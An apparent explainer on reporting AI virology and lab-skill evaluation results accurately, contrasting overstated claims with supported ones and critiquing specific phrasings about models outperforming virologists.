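| "The model beat the 80th percentile of 12 scientists on questions about failed protocols" | "The model has PhD-level laboratory skills" | The test involved no handling, and the scientists' own bench skills are unknown |
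| "The model scored about as well as a typical scientist, and below a strong one, at correcting altered protocols" | "The model can't troubleshoot protocols" | The same model beats experts on other troubleshooting tests |
| "We can't rule out that the model would help a novice, so we are adding safeguards" | "Our tests show that the model helps novices" | No novices took part in the tests |
| "Novices with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often" | "Language models don't help novices in the laboratory" | The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and models have since improved |

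A comparison should also describe accurately the group that the model outscored. In a post about its red-teaming, Anthropic wrote that Claude had gone from underperforming "world-class experts" on virology troubleshooting to comfortably exceeding them. But the expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is an average, and the best of the virologists tested scored well above it. Anthropic also noted in the post that models can't yet do science autonomously at an expert level.

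AI Frontiers wrote that several models outperform most virologists "in troubleshooting practical work in wet labs". Readers could easily take this to mean that a model can replace a virologist in the lab. It would have been accurate to say that the models outperform most virologists "in answering written questions about wet-lab problems".
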